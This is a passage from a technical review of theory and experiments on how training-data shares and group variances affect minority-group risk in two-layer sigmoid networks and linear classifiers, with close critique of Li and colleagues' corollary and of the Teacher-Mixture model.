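$$\text{weight error: } \frac{\sqrt Q}{C}, \qquad \text{average risk: } \frac{Q}{C}, \qquad \text{risk of group } g:\ \frac{\sqrt Q\,\big(m_g+\sqrt{v_g}\big)}{C}.$$

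The shrink factor per step is $1-C/(K^2Q)$, again up to constants, so training is slow when inputs are large and curvature is weak.

The groups' shares affect the bounds only through $Q$ and $C$, which are the same for every group. Any change in shares that lowers the bound for one group therefore lowers it for every group in the same proportion. The bounds cannot show a trade-off between groups like the one in the offset example for least squares, where reallocation helped the minority but hurt the majority.

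### Spread, offset and share

In a corollary, Li and colleagues change one feature of one group and hold the rest fixed. The table gives the resulting orders, where $v$ is the changing group's largest variance, $m$ is the distance of its mean from zero, and $p$ is its share. The positive constants $a$ and $b$ differ from cell to cell.

| Bound on | Very small spread | Large spread | Mean away from zero | Share of the narrowest group | Share of the widest group |
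|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | $1/v^3$ | $v^3$ | $m^4$ up to $m=1$, then $m^{12}$ | $1/(1+p)^2$ | $a-b/(1+p)^2$ |
| Shrink factor per step | $1-bv^3$ | $1-b/(1+v)$ | $1-b/(1+m^2)$ | $1/(1+p)$ | $1-b/(1+p)$ |
| Weight error | $a-bv^3$ | $\sqrt v$ | $1+m$ | $1/(1+\sqrt p)$ | $1+\sqrt p$ |
| Average risk | $a-bv^3$ | $v$ | $1+m^2$ | $1/(1+p)$ | $a-b/(1+p)$ |
| Risk of the changing group | $a-bv^3$ | $v$ | $1+m^2$ | $1/(1+\sqrt p)$ | $1+\sqrt p$ |

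In the first column, the bounds worsen as the group's spread shrinks towards zero, because its contribution to $C$ vanishes with the cube of its variance. If only one group's spread shrinks, the other groups keep $C$ above zero and the risk bounds level off. The requirement of $1/v^3$ examples applies when the spreads of all the groups shrink together.

The second column covers a group that is already wide and becomes wider. The other groups again keep $C$ from falling, but the bounds worsen because of $Q$. Doubling a large variance roughly doubles the bound on the group's risk. Together, these two columns mean the bounds are best at a medium spread.

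The offset in the third column is the distance of the group's mean from zero, because the network has no intercepts. Doubling a large offset roughly quadruples the risk bounds and multiplies the required number of examples by up to 4,096. Li and colleagues connect this to the common practice of shifting data to mean zero before training. But if two groups have different means, the same shift can bring only one of them to zero.

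The last two columns concern minority data. They apply when all the means are equally far from zero and every group's spread is a constant, neither tiny nor growing. Increasing a group's share then improves every bound if that group has the smallest spread and worsens every bound if it has the largest. These cases cover any two groups with unequal spreads, but when there are three or more groups, the corollary leaves out those in between. The average risk is weighted by the training shares, so part of any change in that row comes from the change in weights.

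### Inputs that are too large or too close together

Large inputs do harm because they saturate the sigmoid. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens on both sides. Its slope is 0.10 at an input of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Once a weighted sum is as large as 10, the unit's output is almost exactly 1, and a modest change in the weights barely affects it. An example with such a large sum therefore provides very little information about the exact size of the weights.

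Logistic regression with a single measurement and a true weight of 1 shows both sides of this. The information in one example about the weight is $x^2\phi'(x)$:

| Input $x$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the weight | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

In least squares, the corresponding quantity grows with $x^2$ without limit. Here it peaks near $x=2.4$ and then collapses.

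Small inputs cause a second difficulty, which arises only with two or more hidden units. Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $\phi(t)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac t4$. The network's output is then roughly $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{4K}\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^{\!\top}x$, which depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Adding any vector to $w_1$ and subtracting it from $w_2$ therefore barely changes the predictions. The loss is nearly flat in these directions, so label noise can move the estimated weights far along them.

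The quantity $\rho_g$ captures both effects. For a group with mean zero and the same standard deviation $s$ in every direction, and weights whose smallest singular value is 1 (a measure of how long and how distinct the $K$ weight vectors are), it reduces to

$$\rho(s)=\min\Big\{\operatorname{Var}\big[\phi'(sz)\big],\ \ \mathbb E\big[\phi'(sz)^2z^2\big]-\big(\mathbb E\big[\phi'(sz)z^2\big]\big)^2\Big\},$$

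with $z$ a standard Gaussian variable. If $s$ is tiny, the slope $\phi'(sz)$ is almost the same for every input, its variance is near zero, and $\rho$ shrinks like $s^4$. If $s$ is large, most slopes are close to zero, and $\rho$ falls roughly as $1/s^3$. Evaluating the formula numerically shows the medium range:

| Standard deviation $s$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
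| Contribution to curvature, $s^2\rho(s)$ | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.0123 | 0.0157 | 0.0154 | 0.0082 |
| Risk factor if this is the only group, $1/\rho(s)$ | 3,100 | 470 | 330 | 570 | 1,000 | 12,000 |

Entries can be compared only within a row, because the omitted constants multiply every entry. The risk factor is lowest at a standard deviation between 1 and 2. The contribution to curvature keeps rising until the standard deviation is between 3 and 4.

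### How curvature becomes a bound

The proof uses three lemmas. The first is that the training loss is strongly convex near the true weights, meaning that within a certain radius of them it curves upwards in every direction, with curvature of at least order $C/K^2$. Li and colleagues first prove this for the expected loss, then show that the training loss has nearly the same curvature when $n$ is at least of order $dK^5\log^2 d$. The radius depends on the mixture too, and shrinks when inputs are large or curvature is weak.

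The second lemma locates the bottom of this bowl. Let $c$ be the minimum curvature, $\delta$ the distance from the true weights to the bottom, and $b$ the slope of the training loss at the true weights. The loss at the bottom is no higher than the loss at the true weights, which implies

$$\tfrac12\,c\,\delta^2\le b\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\le\frac{2b}{c}.$$

With unlimited data, the slope $b$ would be zero. With $n$ examples, it is at most of order $\sqrt{KQ\,d\log n/n}$. Dividing this by a curvature of order $C/K^2$ gives the bound on the weight error, which therefore contains a factor of $K^{5/2}$. The same lemma gives the speed of training, which depends on the ratio of the smallest to the largest curvature. The theorem also allows for random errors of at most $\xi$ in the computed gradients, which increase the error bounds by a factor of $1+\xi$.

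The third lemma guarantees that, with enough examples, tensor initialisation places the starting weights inside the bowl, so gradient descent only has to move downhill from there. To turn a weight error into a bound on risk, Li and colleagues multiply it by the steepness of the group's loss. That steepness is at most about the size of the group's inputs, $m_g+\sqrt{v_g}$, so the group's own spread and offset enter a second time.

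### A bound on excess risk

The theorem states bounds on the risk itself that go to zero as $n$ grows. Cross-entropy risk cannot go to zero here, because the labels are random. If an input has a true probability of 0.7, even a model that predicts exactly 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61 on it. The discrepancy arises in the supplement, where the derivation of the group-risk bound begins by equating the group's risk with the difference between the risk of the trained weights and the risk of the true weights. The two would be equal only if the true weights had zero risk. The argument actually bounds this difference, which is the excess risk.

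This does not affect conclusions about a group's share. The lowest achievable risk for a group depends on its inputs and on the shared rule, neither of which changes with $p$, so its risk and its excess risk change by the same amount. Changing a group's spread, however, also changes its lowest achievable risk. In logistic regression with one measurement and a true weight of 1, the lowest achievable loss is about 0.60 for a group with standard deviation 1 and about 0.36 for one with standard deviation 3, because large inputs make the labels more predictable. A wider group can therefore have a lower test loss even when its excess risk is higher.

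The bound is also loose in $n$. Because the true weights minimise every group's risk, each group's risk has zero gradient there, and its excess risk grows with the square of a small weight error. When the number of examples quadruples, a squared weight error of order $d\log n/n$ falls to about a quarter, and so does the excess risk, but the theorem's bound on excess risk only halves.

### Does a wide minority lose from a larger share?

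The expressions in the share columns of the table do not establish whether the risk bound rises or falls with $p$, because they are orders of magnitude, which ignore constant factors. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, $1/(1+\sqrt p)$ always lies between 0.5 and 1. A bound of order $1/(1+\sqrt p)$ is therefore the same as a bound of constant order, and so is one of order $1+\sqrt p$. The closed forms are needed to determine the direction.

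They support the corollary only when the spreads are large enough. Raising the share of the wider group always increases $Q$, which worsens the bound. Its effect on $C$ depends on which group contributes more curvature. Below a standard deviation of about 3, the wider group contributes more, and the gain in curvature can then outweigh the growth in $Q$.

Since these are upper bounds, the actual risk could behave differently. For logistic regression, this can be checked with Ge and colleagues' formula from the previous section, in which a group's large-sample excess risk is proportional to the trace of the product of its Fisher information and the inverse of the training mixture's. The next table applies both formulas to one hidden unit with a weight vector of length 1, ten measurements and two groups with mean zero. In each row, the minority's share rises from 10% to 50% while $n$ stays fixed.

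| Standard deviation, majority | Standard deviation, minority | Minority's risk according to the corollary | Change in the bound | Change in large-sample excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | falls | −40% | +17% |
| 4 | 10 | rises | +92% | −35% |
| 3 | 1 | falls | +26% | +46% |
| 1 | 3 | rises | −35% | −52% |

The bound moves as the corollary states in the first two rows and the opposite way in the last two. The excess risk contradicts the corollary in all four rows. It follows the least-squares pattern, falling as the minority's share grows if the minority is wide and rising if it is narrow.

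This happens because saturation affects only one direction. An example from a wide group gives little information about the length of the weight vector, because its weighted sum is usually far from zero. But some examples from the group have weighted sums near zero and large values in the other nine directions, and these determine the direction of the weight vector very precisely. The bound doesn't account for this because it uses the lowest curvature in any direction for all directions. With only one measurement there are no other directions, and the excess risk in the second row rises by 24%, as the corollary predicts.

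So the corollary is about certain upper bounds for wide groups, and it does not establish that a larger share harms a widely spread minority. It may still describe some networks correctly. Logistic regression lacks the flat valleys that several hidden units create, and the results of Li and colleagues' simulations, which used three hidden units, moved in the direction they predicted, although their proof does not explain that agreement.

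### The conditions behind the theorem

The assumption that matters most for fairness is that all groups follow the same rule. Because one set of weights is best for every group, and the network can represent it exactly, majority examples never pull the model towards an answer that is wrong for the minority. Increasing a group's share can therefore do harm only by displacing more useful examples or making training harder. The theorem does not cover groups with different rules, or networks too small to represent the true rule.

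Knowing the architecture is a strong assumption as well. In practice nobody knows how many hidden units generated the labels, or whether a network did. Initialization also requires the density of the inputs, which a practitioner would have to estimate. The starting weights matter a great deal. In a test with 50 measurements and two units, Li and colleagues found that gradient descent converged from a random start close to the true weights but not from one far away. Ordinary training starts from random weights chosen without knowledge of the true ones.

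The required number of examples is impractically large if taken literally. The constant in front of $d\log^2 d$ includes $K^{14}$, which is about 4.8 million for three hidden units, and the twelfth power of the ratio between the largest and smallest standard deviations across the groups. Li and colleagues treat such quantities as fixed and study how the requirement grows with $d$. This is standard in the field, but it means that a hospital cannot use the theorem to work out how many records to collect.

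The results extend to some other activation functions that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent. They do not extend to the rectified linear unit, a common choice in modern networks. This function outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so it never levels off for large positive inputs, and the argument from saturation would have to change.

Some evidence supports using Gaussian mixtures to stand in for real data. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) makes the same assumption and cites earlier findings that images from generative adversarial networks, which learn to imitate a set of images, resemble such mixtures. In its experiments on generated images of clothes and shoes, a model with a fifth-degree polynomial as its activation function had nearly the same error as the original network. A polynomial does not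 level off at large inputs, so saturation probably mattered little in those tasks. However, the original network was trained for only one gradient step, and generated images may be closer to a Gaussian mixture than photographs are.

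## Simulations and photographs as tests of the theorem

Li and colleagues tested their conclusions on simulated data, photographs of celebrities, and small pictures of animals and aeroplanes. In each case, a larger share of the training data helped one minority and harmed another, in line with their corollary. The simulations are the cleanest test because the experimenter controls everything about the data. In the images, other differences between the groups could have produced the same trends. For a network with a single hidden unit, a direct calculation of the excess risk gives the opposite result.

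### Simulated groups

The simulations stay close to the theorem's assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, each input has five measurements, there are two groups, and the network has three hidden units. All 15 true weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian, so each hidden unit's weight vector typically has length about $\sqrt5$, or 2.2. To save time, Li and colleagues started gradient descent at a random point near the true weights instead of computing the tensor initialisation.

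In the test of minority share, both groups have mean zero. In one version, every measurement has variance 10 in the majority and 1 in the minority. As the minority's share rose from 0 to 0.5, its test loss and the average loss both fell. The other version reverses the variances, and both losses rose as the minority's share went from 0 to 0.3.

Other simulations varied one property of the data at a time:

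| What varied | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of measurements | Equal shares, variance 1, one mean at zero and one at 1 on every measurement | Examples needed grew almost in proportion |
| Distance of one mean from zero | 0 to 5 | More examples needed |
| Standard deviation of one group | 0.1 to 10 | More examples needed at both ends |
| Spread of both groups together | 50,000 examples | Training was fastest when the largest variance was 1 |
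| Number of examples | 2,000 to 60,000, variance 9 | Weight error proportional to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ |
| Minority's spread | 20,000 examples, minority share 0.2 | Minority and average loss fell, then rose |
| Minority's mean | 20,000 examples, minority share 0.2 | Both losses rose with distance from zero |

To estimate how many examples were needed, Li and colleagues trained the network from 20 random starts and counted a success if the fitted weights varied by no more than 0.001. This shows whether different starts lead to the same answer, but that answer could still be inaccurate. In the test of the minority's spread, the loss includes the lowest achievable loss, which also depends on the spread, so the curve doesn't isolate how well the network learned.

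### Noise and crops as a change of spread

Researchers cannot set the covariance of a group of real photographs, so Li and colleagues tried to change it by augmentation, adding altered copies of existing images. They trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, to recognise blond hair in photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity images. The training set had 4,000 images of women and 1,000 of men. They copied 300 of the male images and added independent Gaussian noise of variance $\delta^2$ to every pixel value in the copies. On a test set of 500 men and 500 women, accuracy for men and average accuracy both rose and then fell as the noise increased.

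This agrees with the theory's prediction that a medium spread is best, but adding noise is different from widening the group. In the theorem, a wider group contains inputs further from its mean, and the true rule gives each of them its own label, whereas a noisy copy keeps the label of the original photograph. Suppose we fit a line by least squares to inputs with mean zero and variance 1, and the true slope is 2. Doubling the variance by widening the group leaves the fitted slope at 2, but doubling it by adding noise to all the inputs without changing the labels lowers the slope to 1. Noise therefore acts like a penalty on large weights. A little can prevent overfitting, while a lot hides the signal, so noise would produce the same rise and fall even if the theorem did not apply.

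Noise also has little effect on the quantity in the theorem, the largest variance in any direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If each has a variance of 0.05 and a tenth of the total lies along one direction (perhaps overall brightness), the variance along that direction is about 750. Noise with $\delta^2=1$ adds 1 to that variance in the copies, and less in the group as a whole, where only 300 of 1,300 images are noisy. Yet noise of that size would hide most of the picture from a viewer. The covariance of the network's internal features may change more than that of the pixels, but the noise level doesn't measure that change.

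In a second version, Li and colleagues cut a random square of $w$ by $w$ pixels from each copied image and enlarged it to full size. Accuracy again rose and then fell as $w$ increased. They interpret a larger $w$ as more variance. But a larger square keeps more of the original, and a full-size square is a duplicate, so it seems at least as natural to interpret a larger $w$ as less variance. The experiment is a weak test because a predicted peak somewhere in the middle fits either interpretation.

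They repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, using LeNet-5, an older and smaller network. The majority was 8,000 images of animals and the minority was 2,000 images of aeroplanes, of which they copied and altered 1,000. They found the same rise and fall.

### Exchanging photographs of men and women

The test closest to the question of minority share kept the number of CelebA images at 5,000 and changed the mix of men and women. This is reallocation, since each added image of a man replaces one of a woman. The covariance of the network's features had a norm of 5.18 for men and 4.97 for women. By the corollary, increasing the minority's share should harm that group if it is men and help it if it is women. The two trends in test accuracy were opposite, as predicted. Li and colleagues note some fluctuation when men made up less than 1% of the data, or fewer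 than 50 images, and attribute it to the near absence of men.

But the two norms differ by only about 4%. Raising the men's share from 10% to 50% would increase $Q$, the theorem's measure of input size, by 1.7%. The bound on a group's risk contains the square root of $Q$, so this increase would raise the bound by about 0.8%. If the error rate for men were 10%, a proportional change would be less than 0.1 percentage points, or less than one of the 500 men in the test set, so a visible trend must have a larger cause.

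Hair colour is a candidate, because blond hair is much rarer among the men in CelebA than among the women. Suppose 2% of the men and 24% of the women in the sample are blond. A training set of 500 men and 4,500 women then has 1,090 blond people, while one with 2,500 of each has 650. Raising the men's share therefore removes about 40% of the blond examples, whereas raising the women's share when they are the minority adds some. Whatever the covariances, recognition of blond hair could then get worse as the men's share rises and better as the women's share rises. Overall accuracy for men might not fall, since most men are not blond and a network trained on fewer blond examples makes fewer false guesses of "blond". Separating these effects would require holding the number of blond and non-blond people constant within each sex while changing only the covariance.

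Another experiment used four classes, based on whether a person had blond hair and whether they had pale skin. The theory treats these as two yes-or-no questions and adds their losses. The effect of noise and the opposite trends for men and women appeared again. However, this adds little independent support because the photographs come from the same collection and the groups are still men and women.

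### Animals and aeroplanes

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the two groups are also the two labels, "animal" (birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses) and "aeroplane". According to Li and colleagues, the animals have the larger variance. With 5,000 images in total, increasing the minority group's share again had opposite effects on that group, depending on whether it was animals or aeroplanes, as the corollary would suggest given this difference in variance.

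Here a change in share changes the rule itself. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the densities of animal and aeroplane images. If aeroplanes have share $p$, the probability that an image $x$ shows one is

$$P(\text{aeroplane}\mid x)=\frac{p\,f_2(x)}{p\,f_2(x)+(1-p)\,f_1(x)} .$$

For an image that is equally likely under both densities, the correct probability is 0.1 when $p=0.1$ and 0.5 when $p=0.5$, but in the theorem the true weights stay the same whatever the shares. The formula matters less if every image is easy to classify, though there would then be few errors to explain.

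The change in base rate should help whichever group gains share, because the network becomes more likely to predict that label. This could easily explain an improvement for aeroplanes but not a decline for animals, so the decline is more interesting. Variety among the animals may play a part, since six kinds share one label and some may have very few examples when the training set has few animal images. But this would normally make extra animal images more useful.

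The match with the corollary on CelebA and CIFAR-10 could also arise by chance more easily than it seems. If two groups show opposite trends for some unrelated reason, the wider group will be the one that loses in about half of cases, so both datasets would match by luck about one time in four. No one seems to have replicated the results independently so far.

### Do the face features form two clouds?

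Li and colleagues also tested whether a Gaussian mixture describes CelebA well. They took the features that ResNet-9 computes just before its last layer and fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to them with the EM algorithm, which alternates between assigning points to the Gaussians and re-estimating the Gaussians. The average log-likelihood was 1.63 bits per dimension, compared with 1.08 for a single Gaussian fitted to the same features. When they drew synthetic data from the fitted mixture and fitted a new mixture to it in the same way, the average was 1.80. They conclude that two Gaussians fit the photographs almost as well as they fit data that really come from a mixture.

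Two Gaussian clouds clearly describe the features better than one, but the remaining gap of 0.17 bits per feature adds up to about 44 bits per photograph over the 256 features. The log-density of a single draw from a 256-dimensional Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 16 bits, so the average photograph is distinctly unusual for the fitted mixture.

More importantly, the EM algorithm fits the two clouds without using sex labels. The network learned its features to separate blond from non-blond hair, so the clouds may well correspond to hair colour. A good fit with two components would then be little evidence that each sex forms one Gaussian cloud, as the theorem requires.

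The theorem assumes that the ratio $\tau$ of the largest to the smallest standard deviation is moderate. Most directions in the same feature space have almost no variance, so Li and colleagues kept only the leading ones. Accuracy was 84.0% with the top five directions, 85.0% with the top 25 and 88.5% with all 256. With five, $\tau$ is about 4.6, which is moderate, but one requirement on the number of examples contains $\tau^{12}$, which is more than 90 million.

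The only layer after the feature extractor is a linear one that turns the features into a prediction. For two classes, this layer is logistic regression, which is equivalent to the theorem's network with one hidden unit. If the mixture of features links the photographs to the theory, the one-unit case is the relevant one.

### The one-unit case, step by step

The formula from research on covariate shift contradicted the corollary for groups with ten measurements. It can also be applied to the groups in the share simulation, with five measurements and variances of 1 and 10, although the paper by Li and colleagues does not include this calculation.

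Let $w$ be the true weight vector, $\phi$ the sigmoid and

$$I_g=\mathbb E_g\big[\phi'(w^\top x)\,xx^\top\big]$$

the information that one example from group $g$ carries about the weights. If $I_{\text{mix}}$ is the average of the groups' matrices weighted by their shares, the formula reads

$$\text{excess risk of group } g\approx\frac{1}{2n}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(I_g I_{\text{mix}}^{-1}\right).$$

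Ge and colleagues prove bounds of this order for logistic regression, though under stricter assumptions about the inputs. The factor of one half comes from the second-order expansion of the loss and doesn't affect comparisons between shares.

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and points along the first measurement. Both groups have mean zero and the same variance $v$ in every direction, so the information matrices are diagonal. For each of the four measurements across the direction of $w$, the entry is $v\,\mathbb E[\phi'(\sqrt v z)]$, with $z$ a standard Gaussian variable. For the one along it, the entry is $v\,\mathbb E[\phi'(\sqrt v z)z^2]$. Numerical integration gives:

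| | Variance 1 | Variance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope of the sigmoid | 0.2066 | 0.1103 |
| Information across $w$, per measurement | 0.2066 | 1.103 |
| Information along $w$ | 0.1442 | 0.2482 |

In the first row, saturation lowers the average slope by almost half. But the squared inputs are ten times larger, so a wide example still carries more than five times as much information about each measurement across $w$.

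Now let the wide group be the minority. If it supplies no training data at all, the mixture is just the narrow group, and the trace for the wide group is

$$\frac{0.2482}{0.1442}+4\times\frac{1.103}{0.2066}\approx 1.7+21.4=23.1 .$$

At a share of 0.3, the mixture's information is $0.7\times0.1442+0.3\times0.2482=0.1754$ along $w$ and $0.7\times0.2066+0.3\times1.103=0.4755$ across it. The trace becomes

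$$\frac{0.2482}{0.1754}+4\times\frac{1.103}{0.4755}\approx 1.4+9.3=10.7 .$$

The wide minority's excess risk therefore falls by more than half, from $23.1/(2n)$ to $10.7/(2n)$, over the range where the simulated risk rose. The next table gives both groups' excess risk at other shares.

| Share of the wide group | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide group, in units of $1/(2n)$ | 23.1 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
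| Narrow group, in units of $1/(2n)$ | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The table also covers the other simulation, in which the narrow group is the minority. As the narrow group's share rises from 0 to 0.5 and the wide group's falls from 1 to 0.5, the narrow group's excess risk under the large-sample formula rises from 1.3 to 2.0 units, whereas its simulated risk fell. In both cases the formula behaves as it does in least squares, with the wide group's examples more useful to both groups.

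Whether the closed-form bound rises or falls as the wide group's share grows depends on the length of $w$. At length 1, the bound falls by about 35% as the share goes from 0 to 0.3, so even the bound contradicts the corollary. At length $\sqrt5$, which is typical of a single weight vector in the simulations, the bound roughly doubles over the same range, but the wide group's large-sample excess risk still falls, from about $16/(2n)$ to about $9/(2n)$.

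### Confidence and direction

As with ten measurements, the bound and the excess risk diverge because saturation makes the length of the weight vector hard to estimate, but not its direction. The direction determines which inputs get a higher predicted probability of label 1, and the length determines how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1.

If an input has 0.1 on the first measurement and 10 on the second, tilting the weights from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.1)$ raises the weighted sum from 0.1 to 1.1 and the probability of a 1 from 0.52 to 0.75. If the second measurement were 1, the same tilt would raise the probability only to 0.55. Labels near the boundary therefore help reveal small errors in the direction of the weights when the other measurements are large.

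Most inputs from a very wide group lie too far from the boundary to help much in estimating the length of $w$. When that length is $\sqrt5$, an example from the group with variance 10 carries less information along $w$ than one from the group with variance 1 (0.033 against 0.050), but far more in each direction perpendicular to $w$ (0.55 against 0.14). With five measurements, the wide group's examples are therefore more informative in four directions and less informative in one.

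Recent work on logistic regression finds the same division. Making every input ten times larger has the same effect on the labels as making the weight vector ten times longer, so results about long weight vectors also apply to wide inputs. *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (2026) describes error bounds for Gaussian inputs in which a longer weight vector makes the direction easier to estimate and the length harder. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) studies when a best-fitting weight vector exists. None exists if some plane separates all the 1s in the training data from all the 0s. In that extreme case, a longer vector always fits better, so the model cannot learn how confident to be. Very wide inputs make such separation more likely because their labels are nearly deterministic.

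Errors in the estimated weights can matter even in directions that do not affect the label. In a logistic example, Ge and colleagues move the target group a distance $r$ at right angles to the rule's direction $w$. This leaves the label probabilities unchanged, but the trace grows from order $d$ to order $d+r^2$, because the weight estimated from the training data in the direction of the move is not exactly zero.

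The experiments with photographs measured accuracy. A logistic model with no intercept predicts a 1 whenever $w^\top x$ is positive, regardless of the length of $w$. Saturation can therefore make the model's probabilities too extreme or not extreme enough, but changing the length of $w$ alone cannot make a right answer wrong. If a larger share of men really lowered accuracy for men, poor estimates of confidence in the last layer are probably not the reason.

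### Why the simulations might differ

The simulated networks had three hidden units, but the calculation covers only one. Having several units creates directions in weight space along which the loss is nearly flat, which logistic regression lacks. Even so, a rough estimate suggests that examples with higher variance remain more informative. With three units and input variance $v$, the information about one unit's weights in directions perpendicular to its weight vector is approximately proportional to $v\,\mathbb E[\phi'^2]$. For weight vectors of length $\sqrt5$, this is 0.027 at variance 1 and 0.093 at variance 10. The estimate ignores interactions between errors in different units, so it is suggestive at best.

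The bound does not explain the simulated result any better. With three units, it depends on the smallest singular value of the weight matrix, which is usually near 1 for random weights like these. At that value, the closed-form bound falls as the wide minority's share rises to 0.3. So the simulated risk agreed with the corollary, but probably not with the formula the corollary comes from.

Training is a more promising explanation. The theorem's step size is proportional to $1/Q$, so it shrinks as the inputs become larger. With a wide minority, $Q$ rises from 1 to 3.7 as the minority share goes from 0 to 0.3, and the step size falls by 73%. With a narrow minority, $Q$ falls from 10 to 5.5 as the share goes from 0 to 0.5, and the step size rises by 82%. If every network trained for the same number of steps, those with a larger share of the wide group would end further from the minimum, and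 those with a larger share of the narrow group would end closer to it. Both effects match the direction of the simulation results. Steeper curvature in wide data would offset some of the effect, so the number of steps matters.

The average losses also suggest that something other than sampling error affected the simulations. The lowest achievable cross-entropy for three units, averaged over random weights, is roughly 0.62 at variance 1 and 0.54 at variance 10. Raising the wide group's share from 0 to 0.3 should lower the average loss by more than 0.02 because the wide group's labels are easier to predict. The excess risk is much smaller. For a fully trained network with 15 weights, it averages about $15/(2n)$ over the training mixture at any share, or 0.0004 with 20,000 examples.

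But the average loss rose, and it fell in the reverse experiment, where it should have risen. The plotted values may exclude the lowest achievable loss. In that case, the average should have been flat for fully trained networks, so these networks must have been far from the minimum. That would be odd, since they started near the true weights, unless the training steps were large enough to move them away.

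In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues analyse gradient descent theoretically for groups that differ in both size and variance. They find a large region in which a model trained on all the data tends to learn little beyond the majority's traits. In that region, a minority's risk depends on how long training continues as well as on what the model could eventually learn from the data.

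Repeating the share simulation with more steps and several values of $n$ would help show whether the excess risk comes from sampling or from unfinished training. Excess risk from sampling shrinks as $n$ grows and does not change once training has converged, while excess risk from unfinished training falls with more steps and hardly depends on $n$. If the wide minority's excess risk still rose with its share after full convergence, and fell in proportion to $1/n$, the three-unit network would differ from logistic regression in a way that neither the bound nor the one-unit calculation explains.

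## A linear classifier on groups of different width

Li and colleagues proved bounds on a loss but measured accuracy in their tests on photographs, and a group's width can affect loss and accuracy differently. In *Bias-inducing geometries* (preprint 2022, published in *Physical Review E* in 2025), Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues introduced the Teacher-Mixture model, which lets theorists calculate the accuracy of one classifier on two groups of different width. They found that the classifier can be more accurate on a narrow minority than on the majority, even when the minority makes up only 10% of the training data.

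### Two clouds, two rules, one classifier

Each input consists of $d$ measurements and comes from one of two Gaussian clouds:

$$\text{majority: } \mathcal N(\mu,\ \Delta_1 I), \qquad \text{minority: } \mathcal N(-\mu,\ \Delta_2 I).$$

The two group means lie on opposite sides of zero, at equal distances from it. Within each group, the variance is the same in every direction, $\Delta_1$ for group 1 and $\Delta_2$ for group 2. The minority supplies a share $p$ of the training examples. A linear rule, which physicists call a teacher, determines each group's labels. The rule is a unit vector $u_g$, and the label of an example $x$ is $+1$ if $u_g^\top x$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The cosine $q=u_1^\top u_2$ measures how similar the two rules are, and at $q=1$ the groups share one rule. The alignment $m=\mu^\top u_g$ is the distance from a group's mean to the boundary between its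 two labels.

A single linear classifier then learns from the pooled examples. Its prediction is the sign of $w^\top x$, and training finds the $w$ that minimises a convex loss plus a penalty on large weights.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solve the model in the limit where $n$ and $d$ both grow while $n/d$ stays fixed. At $n/d=0.5$, a problem with 1,000 measurements has 500 examples, 50 of them from a minority with a share of 10%. The large-sample formula for least squares doesn't apply with so few examples. But in this limit, chance differences between training sets average out, so the accuracy on each group depends only on the classifier's length and its alignment with the two rules and the offset.

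Sarao Mannelli and colleagues find those few numbers with the replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets. The calculation needs the average of a logarithm over all possible training sets, which is hard to compute directly. The method instead averages the $k$-th power of the quantity inside the logarithm, which describes $k$ copies of the classifier trained on the same data, and then lets $k$ shrink to zero as though it were a continuous number. The full title of their paper, *Bias-inducing geometries*, includes the phrase "exactly solvable" for the model, but no general proof justifies taking $k$ to zero in this way.

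### Unequal accuracy under a shared rule

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tested groups that share a rule, with $n/d=0.5$, $q=1$ and $m=0.5$, and found that their accuracy still differed. When the groups had different variances, the gap remained even if they supplied equal numbers of examples. The wider group did worse and could need more than a proportional share of the data to catch up. In the same setting, a narrow minority with a 10% share can do better than the majority.

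The reason is that the labels are less balanced in a narrower group. In a group with variance $\Delta$, the more common label has frequency $\Phi(m/\sqrt\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. If $m=0.5$, this is 69% for a group with variance 1 and 94% for a group with variance 0.1. Most of the narrow group lies on one side of the boundary, so even a poor classifier labels most of it correctly.

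Suppose training has found a classifier whose cosine with the shared rule is 0.6, and whose error is at right angles to the offset. The properties of Gaussian variables then give its accuracy:

| | Narrow group (variance 0.1) | Wide group (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the common label | 94% | 69% |
| Accuracy, all examples | 84% | 72% |
| Accuracy, common label | 86% | 75% |
| Accuracy, rare label | 62% | 67% |

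Both columns describe the same classifier, so the difference in accuracy is not caused by which group supplied more training data. A group's share of the training data affects the accuracies in this example only by changing how good the classifier is.

Without the offset, the accuracy gap between the groups disappears. If both groups have mean zero, the classifier errs only on inputs that fall between its boundary and the true one. The probability of an error is then the angle between the two boundaries divided by 180 degrees, whatever the variance. If the cosine of that angle is 0.6, accuracy is 70% for both groups. This agrees with the supplement to *Bias-inducing geometries*, where the gap vanishes if the groups share a rule and $m=0$. If $m$ isn't zero, more data shrinks the gap.

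### What a ratio of accuracies hides

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measure bias with a disparate-impact ratio, which they define as one group's test accuracy divided by the other's. (In American employment law, disparate impact usually concerns how often each group receives a favourable decision.) A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. In the table above, the ratio is 1.16 in favour of the narrow group.

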